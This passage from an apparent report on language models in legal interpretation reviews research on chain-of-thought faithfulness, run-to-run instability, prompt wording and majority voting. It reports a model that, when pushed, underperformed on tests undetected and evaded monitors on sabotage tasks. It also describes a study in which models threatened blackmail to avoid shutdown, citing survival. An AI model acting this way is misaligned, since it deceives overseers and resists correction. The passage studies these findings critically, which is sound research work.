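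More recent work compares a model's written reasoning with its activations. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the activations to predict whether a model would use a hint. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the whole reasoning text. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than the second model. These results suggest that a careful reader of the text misses a good deal. They don't show that the answer was fixed from the start, because the early probe may only have recognised which hints are persuasive.

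Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to detect where a model's written reasoning doesn't match its computation. At each token of the reasoning, they use a projection like the Jacobian lens to list the concepts active in each layer, then train a classifier on how those concepts emerge and reach the output. They report that the method carries over to other datasets and types of model. Like the lens, it requires access to the model's weights.

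Hint tests also cover only the causes that testers plant. A model that mentioned the partner every time could still fail to disclose that its answer was influenced by the word "landscaper", which was already in the prompt.

### Less to read in the newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought is less likely to contain evidence of its misbehaviour. Astra also has more control over what its chain of thought contains. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

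OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But the decrease in monitorability appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations as well as the adversarial tests, according to a passage from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9 says that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability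 across settings.

These evaluations test for misbehaviour, so a model could score badly on them and still explain accurately why it read "landscaping" broadly. Still, a factor's absence from a model's reasoning is now weaker evidence that the factor had no effect. If Astra's reasoning about a defendant's sentence never mentions the defendant's name, a lawyer can't conclude much about whether the name affected the answer.

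Future models may write out even less of their reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before each token. AI safety experts worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

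### Asking the model what mattered

A user can also ask the model which part of the prompt mattered most. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, published in August 2026, compares such replies with what the model does. In one of its nine main tasks, the researchers delete each of a prompt's three components in turn and measure a *flip rate*, which here means the share of pairs of runs, one with the component and one without, that give different answers. They then separately ask the model which deletion would change its answer most.

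One prompt is the puzzle about Kalinda and her mother. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the correct answer, 1 hour, in every run of the full prompt.

| Component removed | Answers in five runs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the puzzle and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

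Opus named the instruction, the one component with no measured effect. Its explanation was that the instruction would push its answer below 1, for example to 0.5, but its answers had never followed the instruction. An intelligent stranger might give the same explanation after reading the prompt.

Across six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the average score on this task was 0.812. Random guessing can also score well, because by default the study runs each version of the prompt only once, so components often tie, and any of the tied components counts as correct. For example, if no deletion changes the answer in half of the prompts and exactly one does in the other half, guessing would score 0.67, because every reply is correct in the first half and a random guess is correct a third of the time in the second.

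The study therefore also reports *skill*, a model's score minus the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular example, such as always choosing the first component. A skill of 0 is no better than the rule, and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 over the nine tasks. Two tasks, predicting one's own full output and writing an edit that changes one's answer, raise these averages because their simple rule scores zero. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.108 over all nine tasks but about −0.01 over the other seven.

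Some of the errors may come from the measurement. In the trampoline example, deleting an irrelevant sentence gives a flip rate of 0.42 and deleting the definition gives 0.50, a difference that is hard to detect even with many runs. The study specifies a temperature of zero to limit this noise, but OpenAI and Anthropic require a temperature of 1 when their models reason before answering. A model that correctly named the definition could therefore easily get no credit.

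The researchers then trained three open models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards replies that match the measured behaviour.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill before training | −0.007 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Average skill after training on all tasks | 0.092 | 0.120 | 0.127 |
| Share of the gain in raw score due to better predictions | 45% | 88% | 38% |
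| Skill at naming the component, before | −0.026 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| The same, after training on all tasks | −0.018 | 0.041 | 0.102 |
| The same, after training on that task alone | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.137 |

Training helped, but more than half of the gain in raw scores for Llama and GPT-OSS came from putting replies in the required format. Llama remained no better than the simple rule at naming the component.

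If a model had special access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model could. The study found no consistent advantage. After training, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. The replies may therefore draw mostly on general knowledge of how models behave. The researchers recommend treating the replies as advice to check against measured behaviour. The same caution applies when a judge asks a chatbot whether it is reliable.

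Another of their examples compares such predictions with reasoning written during the task. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the question asks for their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one pound less than the calculation gives. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Opus 4.7 in three. When asked whether the note would change their answer, all three models answered no, but in the sample transcripts from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the reasoning explicitly discusses the note and concludes that it should be followed. A lawyer who wants to know what influenced an answer should save any reasoning that came with it, since asking the model afterwards may produce a less accurate account. That reasoning may not be available, as with Opus, which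 showed no separate reasoning text for this problem.

### Starting again from the middle

With an open model, a researcher can test the reasoning sentence by sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) keep the text up to a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest 100 times, and compare the final answers with and without that sentence.

Suppose one run on the trampoline prompt contains the sentence "Landscaping means altering the visible features of land." From just after that sentence, 95 of 100 new continuations end in "covered". From just before it, 70 of 100 do. The sentence seems to add 25 percentage points, but that understates its effect, because in 60 of the second batch the model wrote a sentence with the same meaning again. Of the 40 continuations that took a different line, only 13 ended in "covered", or about 33%. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count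 only replacements that differ in meaning, which a program judges by comparing lists of numbers that represent the sentences. Their measure is

$$\text{importance}(S) = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible answers, and the two probabilities are the shares of continuations that reach $a$ without and with the sentence $S$. The result is zero if the shares are identical. For this sentence it is 1.41, or 0.32 if the 60 repeats are included.

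This method combines attribution and variance in one measurement, because it scores each sentence by how much it shifts the distribution of answers over repeated runs. It works only when the answers vary, because if every continuation ends in "covered", every sentence scores zero. Bogdan and colleagues therefore chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved in 25% to 75% of runs. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations, probably because the plan had already determined which calculations would follow.

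An older method, which stops the model partway and forces it to answer at once, can miss the importance of a sentence whose effect comes later. In one problem, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. That is wrong, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. At sentence 13, the model begins converting the number to decimal, which leads it to the right answer, 19. Resampling shows that accuracy rises sharply at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer there shows no such rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

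The method takes a great deal of computing. The reasoning texts averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence means generating about 14,400 continuations per text. Like leave-one-out ablation, the method can also miss overlapping causes, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Stated reasons that made no difference

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to test a stated motive. In its scenario, an AI model reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down that afternoon. Four open reasoning models sometimes threatened to expose him, and their reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

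A model often repeats an idea later if someone removes it, so the researchers resampled until the idea no longer appeared and then compared the outcomes. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, which is effectively zero because chance alone produces about 0.01 with two possible outcomes and 100 runs on each side. Sentences that planned the threat had more influence.

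So a reason can appear in the text before a decision and contribute almost nothing to it. The threat of shutdown may still have mattered, because the emails about it stayed in the prompt throughout and could have influenced the model whether or not it wrote about survival. Testing that would require changing the emails. Similarly, resampling can test whether the trampoline model's statement "because installing the trampoline alters the visible features of the yard" affects its answer, but testing the effect of the policy's definition requires editing the policy.

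Macar and colleagues also found a problem with tests that insert text into a model's reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did with mistakes. They added sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or by other models had little effect on the outcome. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, the effects were much larger, and some types of sentence stopped the blackmail completely. So if an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, it may only be because the mistake didn't fit what came before, and the reasoning could still affect the answer.

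### Influence without a mention

The same researchers studied how a hint affects a model's answer when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with notes such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more sentences, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider.

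The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had selected texts that ended in the hinted answer. The share must approach 100% by the end of any such text, even one written without a hint. Comparing these texts with unhinted ones that reached the same answer would separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the selection. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of course, appeared 30% less often when a hint was present, and this result supports their account better.

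Their study of job applications is closer to a legal problem. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, based on résumés that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Models almost never mention race or gender in such reasoning. Instead, the names changed how often certain ordinary reasons appeared, for example that a candidate was overqualified. Sentences favouring an interview tended to appear more often for the group that got more interviews, although the correlation was weak (0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect. That figure may be too high if some sentences only state the decision.

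This pattern resembles what employment lawyers call pretext. Each reason the model gives can be true of the candidate and can even affect the decision, while the candidate's name affects which reasons the model gives. Detecting the name's effect takes many runs with each name, because it can't be seen in a single explanation.

### When the model needs the text

Reasoning text still has some value despite these results. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes a token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Macar and colleagues cite a finding by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires a chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that the difficulty of the task affects how much the text influences the answer. It tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning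 and measuring what follows, but this could understate the text's importance if the inserted sentences don't fit the surrounding reasoning.

Legal questions differ in whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to answer them. A model can answer in a single token whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, so the analysis it writes around that token may have no effect on the answer. But if a policy requires notice within 60 days of discovering a claim, excludes holidays, and allows an extension if the insurer replied late, few models could reliably work out whether notice was on time without writing out the steps. If the model miscounts the days in those steps and its answer follows from the miscount, the text shows where the answer went wrong.

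A rough way to check whether the reasoning affects the verdict is to ask for the verdict alone in a few hundred runs, then ask again with reasoning. If "covered" appears in 70% of runs without reasoning and 95% with it, the reasoning is changing the outcome and deserves a close reading. If both figures are 70%, the reasoning may be unnecessary, though it could also be changing verdicts in both directions so that the changes cancel out. Even necessary reasoning can be incomplete. For example, the model may have needed to choose a definition of landscaping to reach a verdict, and the word "landscaper" may have influenced that choice without appearing in the reasoning.

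## How stable are models' answers to legal questions?

The 14–6 split on Snell's trampoline is invented, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured such splits on 500 real disputes. The disputes come from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented, so experienced judges had disagreed about each one. The researchers left out very long cases, very short ones (which are often decided on procedure), and cases that depended on a particular state's law. They had OpenAI's model o1 condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. They told it to make the two sides' arguments equally strong and to change the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the training data of the models being tested.

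Three models then received every question 20 times, at temperature zero, and had to say which party should win.

| Model (all from 2024) | Questions with both verdicts in 20 runs | Chance that two runs disagree, averaged over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 1% to 6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4% to 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 5% to 27% |

The last column is calculated from the middle one. The 20 runs on an unstable question split somewhere between 19–1 and 10–10. Two runs picked at random from those 20 disagree 10% of the time if the split is 19–1 and 53% of the time if it is 10–10. GPT-4o was unstable on 43% of the questions, so two lawyers who each asked it the same question once would have got opposite answers at most 23% of the time. The real figure is probably well below that, because GPT-4o's answers to many of its unstable questions were nearly unanimous.

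The companies have since replaced all three models, so these percentages may not describe current ones. The results hint that reasoning models are more stable. o1 ran only at a temperature of 1, yet it was unstable on just 14 of 50 questions, or 28%. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o has a p-value of 4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme read this as a 96% chance that o1 is the more stable model. A p-value doesn't give that probability, but the result is still some evidence that o1 is more stable.

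### Sound reasons for both sides

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had found for opposite parties on the same question, and judged none of the analyses unsound. The answers differed because the model weighed the competing arguments differently from run to run. In a dispute over a restriction on commercial speech, for example, whether a run upheld the restriction depended on whether it found that the restriction went further than the state's interest required, which is what the legal test asks.

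A lawyer who checks a single answer carefully would therefore probably not notice the problem.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models with James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The comparison is only partly fair, because a model's odds, unlike a coin's, depend on the facts and arguments in the prompt. But if a model finds for one side in 70% of runs and for the other in 30%, chance still determines which verdict a particular litigant gets.

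Judges on these panels disagree with each other far more often than two runs of any of the models do. The panels normally split 2–1, so two judges picked at random from the same panel would disagree two times out of three. The rate is this high because the researchers chose cases with a dissent. It also measures variation between judges, whereas the closest human equivalent of a second run would be one judge deciding the same case again with no memory of the first decision.

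The models were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three, about twice as many as would be expected if the models' instability were unrelated, and the correlations between their stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. A law firm that identified the unstable questions for one model couldn't assume that the same questions would be unstable for another. Legal difficulty may still matter, because all the questions were hard and the summaries deliberately balanced the arguments, so difficulty couldn't vary much. Questions with a settled answer would presumably produce far fewer changes of verdict, but a study of split appeals can't show how many.

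### Reading the same judgment twice

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to list the legal issues that Italian tax judgments decide and the citations relevant to each. One such issue was whether a snail farm that wasn't yet producing could deduct the VAT on a tractor. Listing issues looks more clerical than choosing a winner, so one might expect the model's answers to vary less. The researchers set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed, and ran the model twice on 50 judgments.

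The first run listed 78 issues and the second listed 83. A tax-law expert matched the two lists by content and found 63 issues in common. The F1 score here measures the overlap between the lists:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 63}{78 + 83} = 78.3\%$$

The citations for those 63 issues overlapped by 73.2%, with no overlap for seven of the issues. Two tax-law experts had separately annotated 20 of the same judgments, which allows a comparison with humans.

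| Comparison | Overlap on issues | Overlap on citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the model | 78.3% | 73.2% |
| Two experts | 88.1% | 97.1% |
| The model and an expert | 72.7% to 83.6% | 73.8% to 74.8% |

The gap on issues is not firmly established, because the experts' figure has a 95% interval from 79% to 98%. One expert listed 47 issues and the other listed 37 of the same 47, so the experts differed only in how many issues they recognised. But the two runs of the model each found issues that the other missed (15 in one run and 20 in the other).

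The gap on citations is much larger, but the comparison favours the experts. Both experts listed citations for the same issue as worded by the model, while each run worded the issue afresh, and a slightly different question can call for different authorities. The runs also included some invented citations that a separate program normally filters out. On the 50 judgments, that filter reduced the share of invented citations from 11.7% to 0.9%. These differences probably explain part of the 24-point gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

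Piccioli and colleagues conclude that much of the model's apparent disagreement with the experts is run-to-run variance rather than a steady difference in judgment. They processed about 330,000 judgments and based their main results on a single run, so a lawyer who searches the resulting database for an issue may find nothing because the model left it out on that run. The prompt asks for the main issues, "typically one or two", and choosing them leaves more room for variation than the word "extraction" suggests.

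### One question in nine wordings

All of these runs used identical prompts, but Purushothama and colleagues varied the wording of their insurance questions. They reordered the answers, inserted a "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was covered. They tested 15 models on 138 scenarios, and all nine wordings produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs.

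If every verdict were a coin toss, all nine wordings would agree about once in 256 attempts, giving about 8 unanimous pairs, so the result is hardly better than chance by this measure. But unanimity is a strict standard, and counting only unanimous pairs misses large differences between models. GPT-4 had only 5 unanimous scenarios, but at least eight wordings agreed on 68 of the 138, and at least seven agreed on 125. Three more of the unanimous pairs came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but its consistency is no sign of understanding, because it answered "not covered" to the plain question in all 138 scenarios.

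Part of the inconsistency probably comes from a preference for certain words. "Yes" means "covered" in reply to "Is John covered?" but "not covered" in reply to "Is John not covered?" A model that always answered yes, and always picked option A when the options were lettered, would answer "covered" in five of the nine wordings and "not covered" in the other four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split 5–4 on 129 of the 138 scenarios, which fits this pattern. Such a model hardly uses the policy, so its inconsistency doesn't come from interpreting the policy differently from one wording to the next.

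One objection to the study is that some of its wordings would confuse people too. Purushothama and colleagues accept that "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance?" is complex even for humans. The 1,338 people in the earlier survey were asked only whether the policyholder was covered, so we don't know how consistently people would answer all nine wordings. The researchers partly answer the objection by setting aside the four wordings that most often produced a verdict different from the rest. The models' verdicts on the remaining five still all agreed in only 33% of cases, compared with the 6% expected from coin tosses. A strict critic could ask for more wordings to be dropped, because the five include "Is John not covered?", to which a plain "no" is ambiguous in everyday English.

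Another objection is that most of the 15 models had little of the later training that commercial chatbots receive. Purushothama and colleagues chose these models to test Newsom's argument, which relies on the breadth of the training data. The study gives good evidence that training on a great deal of text isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about the chatbots that judges use. GPT-4, which had additional training, was the most consistent model in the study.

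The results matter even to people who would never write a double negative, because a party could try several wordings and show the court only the one that helped. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs, a party could have obtained either verdict by choosing among the nine wordings.

Jonathan Choi tested a wider range of wordings in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). According to Purushothama and colleagues, he took five contract scenarios from earlier work by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. Arbel and Hoffman had tried 20 machine-written paraphrases. The larger number cuts the margin of error on the share of "yes" answers from as much as 22 percentage points to about 2. Choi found that answers depended considerably on wording across models, training methods and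 ways of reading the output. But his paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, so some of the changed answers may have been correct responses to a changed question. Nine hand-written forms avoid that problem but cover far fewer of the ways a lawyer might put the question.

### The case for using models anyway

Arbel and Hoffman argue in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that models can already help courts and parties interpret contract terms, and that they are good enough for many cases that now require more expensive methods. In their view, a model only needs to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfectly accurate.

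That is a reasonable standard, and the alternatives are weak. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) notes that judges sometimes pick the dictionary whose definition suits their preferred reading and barely explain the choice. Surveys of ordinary speakers can cost thousands of dollars, too much to commission whenever a word is in dispute. But cherry-picking is easier to detect with dictionaries than with models, because there are only so many dictionaries and the other side can look up the definitions that a judge passed over. Someone using a model can try a practically unlimited number of prompts, and the discarded answers leave no public record unless somebody keeps them.

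Martínez offers the defenders' best numbers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Martínez asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and language models questions of ordinary meaning from decided US cases. GPT-4's answer matched that of most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear lay majority. Martínez concludes that models can match the lay consensus at least as often as courts do.

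If that is right, any judge who claims to follow ordinary meaning will have difficulty justifying the rejection of models as too inaccurate. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should think twice before relying on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no dependable warning when it is. Both points have force. An average accuracy of 78% may be a good reason to prefer the model across many cases, but a litigant needs to know whether the model is wrong in their own case, which can't be determined from the average.

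The insurance study produced a similar figure. With the plain question and the best possible cut-off, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the survey respondents' majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The researchers needed the respondents' answers to find the best cut-off, so a judge who had only the model would probably do somewhat worse.

One of GPT-4's errors concerned a sculptor who fills her bath with paint. The bath cracks, and the paint damages her floor and walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". Only 17% of respondents thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 percentage points higher than "not covered". If GPT-4 sampled its answers from those probabilities, it would answer "covered" in at least 85% of runs, so repeating the question would make the wrong answer look more certain.

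Scher compared GPT-4 Turbo with judges instead of laypeople. He used the model's log-probabilities to see whether it treated a legal text as ambiguous in eight cases from the Ninth Circuit, another federal court of appeals. The model differed from the court in four. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the rate of disagreement runs from 16% to 84%, which is too wide to establish much. The courts are also an uncertain standard. Scher cites Justice Kavanaugh's observation that judges have different thresholds for calling a text clear, so a different panel might have agreed with the model in some of the four cases.

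### Two gaps

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) give the fullest reply to the defenders in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They argue that any empirical method of legal interpretation has to close two gaps. The *reliability gap* concerns whether the method gives consistent and reproducible results, and the *epistemic gap* concerns whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

They examine reliability using the defenders' own examples, including Newsom's trampoline, and find that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt often change the answer in ways that would alter the outcome of the case. They compare the defenders' experiments to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The comparison fits a single chatbot query well but fits Newsom's second experiment, in *Deleon*, less well, because he fixed his question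 and asked it thirty times, though still in only one wording.

Their example of the epistemic gap is a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. Even if the survey had a huge sample and a perfect protocol, and gave the same result every time it was repeated, it would measure only what those people believe about the sun.

Grimmelmann and colleagues add that closing one gap can fail to close the other. Arbel and Hoffman take precise measurements inside a model, which makes the results more reproducible but doesn't explain why those numbers should measure meaning. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude entire case files, had it write judicial opinions, and accepted them as authoritative largely because they were persuasive. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert found sound analyses on both sides of the same question, so a persuasive opinion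 for one party is no evidence that the model wouldn't write an equally persuasive one for the other.

The reliability objection is more likely to go out of date than the epistemic one. Petersen and colleagues followed up the insurance study with GPT-5 and new human judgments. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes of wording, although the follow-up used fewer wordings. Its answers still didn't correlate well with people's, so the epistemic objection still applies to that model. This suggests that showing models are consistent won't be enough to defend them.

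### Stable for the wrong reason

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict if the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation in recent freedom-of-expression cases. One prompt gave only brief instructions, another set out an expert's step-by-step method, and a third used a method the model had drawn from the court's official guide. The predictions look stable across prompts. In the main comparison, which covers 22 cases, the predictions from any two prompts differed in at most one case.

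The model was right in 17 or 18 of the 22 cases, depending on the prompt. But the court found a violation in 17 of them, so always answering "violation" would have been right 17 times. The model's answers may therefore have been consistent because it tends to predict the usual outcome however the instructions are worded. A model with that tendency would get the cases in which a state was entitled to restrict speech wrong.

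The same problem affects the use of language models to grade legal reasoning. Three models from different companies and three senior law students scored how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had analysed each case. Agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students' figure is low partly because nearly all their scores were near the top of the scoring scale, usually within a point of each other. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable graders but not a valid substitute for human ones. Agreement between models is weak evidence in the split appeals too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with each other 79% of the time, but each agreed with the courts only just over half the time.

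*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) gives an even clearer example of stable error. It tested rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B", which are common in statutes and insurance policies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 7 of 68 scenarios under an invented law on certifying people for spaceflight. The researchers ran each of the seven ten more times and got no correct answer in 70 runs, so these answers would score perfectly on agreement between runs.

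They then tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately. Errors rose from 7 to 24 because the model now applied exemptions to people who didn't qualify. The set of scenarios it got wrong also varied slightly between runs, whereas with the original prompt the same seven had failed every time. Changing the prompt can therefore affect the run-to-run variance as well as the verdicts, so a stability figure measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

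### A finding that disappeared

When Simpson and colleagues repeated the spaceflight test in April 2026 with the same prompt, test program and model name, Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 scenarios correctly. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, because each scenario that failed earlier had failed ten times out of ten. On a set of construction insurance claims, GPT-5.4 went from 96.6% to 100%, but that change involves only two scenarios. The researchers conclude that companies alter models without notice, and that an accuracy figure can't be relied on after the date of the test. They work for a company that makes a rule-based alternative, which gives them a reason to stress this, but they have published their scenarios and programs for others to check.

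They also withdrew one of their own findings. Earlier versions of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 difficult insurance scenarios right when set to use little reasoning, compared with 10 of 11 at its default setting. This suggested that more reasoning helps with nested exceptions. But when they reran the same scenarios at the low setting and logged every call, the model got all 11 right.

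The original result was weak evidence. The difference between scores of 7 and 10 out of 11 has a p-value of about 31%, so chance could easily have produced it. But a fault in the test may also explain it. The researchers could find no saved program that reproduced the first figure, and the program they had kept didn't use the low-reasoning setting. They suspect a fault because they had already found one. An earlier version of the paper reported that another model, GPT-5.3, answered 3 of 11 questions correctly. The test program had been cutting off some responses before the model reached its verdict, then counting the empty responses as errors. After they fixed this, the score rose to 7 out of 11.

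A similar fault could distort a measurement of stability. If a program cuts off 6 of 20 trampoline runs and records them as "not covered", a model that always answers "covered" will appear to split 14–6. Saving the full text of every run would reveal the mistake. No such record survives for the withdrawn result to show whether the test was faulty or the model had changed.

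## Can the variation be reduced, and what does that hide?

A lawyer who has no access to a deterministic mode can still get a steadier verdict by running the prompt several times and taking the most common answer. Researchers call this *self-consistency*. If one run on the trampoline prompt answers "covered" with probability 0.70, the majority of five runs does so with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

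If Snell's lawyer and the insurer's lawyer each ran the model five times and took the majority answer, they would get the same answer 73% of the time, up from 58% with one run each. With 15 runs, the majority answer would be "covered" 95% of the time. Voting helps less when single runs are more evenly split. If a single run answers "covered" 55% of the time, the majority of five runs does so only 59% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 270 runs.

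Voting also strengthens the model's lean toward one answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the model says "covered" in 70% of runs but the correct answer is "not covered", a single run is right 30% of the time and a majority vote of five runs only 16%. The usual argument for voting is that correct runs agree with each other and wrong runs don't. This holds for a sum, which has many possible wrong answers, but not for a yes-or-no question, where every wrong run gives the same answer.

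*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting does harm. Two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. The vote was less likely to be right than a single run on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose by about 3 and 4 points, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. These were weak models on hard questions, and a stronger model's most common answer should be right more often.

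Reasoning has mixed effects on voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and changed nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. On one set of four-option questions, the rate rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. But with reasoning on, fewer than half the runs were right on 14% of questions, down from 37%, so a vote could go wrong on fewer questions. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to the runs in which a model seemed more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

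### Panels of different models

Different models might make different mistakes, so a panel of them could do better than repeated runs of one model. Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing*, entered such a panel in a competition on Japanese law. For each question, the panel had to decide whether a statement from the bar examination follows from a given article of the Civil Code. Its nine members were combinations of six models, from three families, with different prompts. Individually, they answered 80% to 85% of 258 practice questions correctly. Their majority vote was right on 91.9%, compared with 87.2% for the best panel built from a single model. The 91.9% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the nine members that did best together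 on those same questions. However, on 82 new questions, the vote was right on 77, or 93.9%.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found no such benefit. On 305 multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but this is too strong, because the vote did better than the average model, which scored about 75%. They also infer that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is very weak evidence, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

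The two results probably differ because the Japanese panel's members were about equally good, while the Colombian panel's ranged from 58% to 91%, so its weaker models could outvote the best ones. The same thing seems to have happened to the Japanese panel in a harder task, where a program had to find the relevant articles first and also retrieved irrelevant ones. The panel got 71 of 82 questions right, while one of its models alone, with a prompt that set out the steps of a legal analysis, got 75.

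Shared errors limit what any panel can add. If $K$ models are about equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries roughly as much information as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that grade other models' answers, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. However many models joined, a panel with that correlation could never be worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine graders from seven model families at about 2.2 independent ones.

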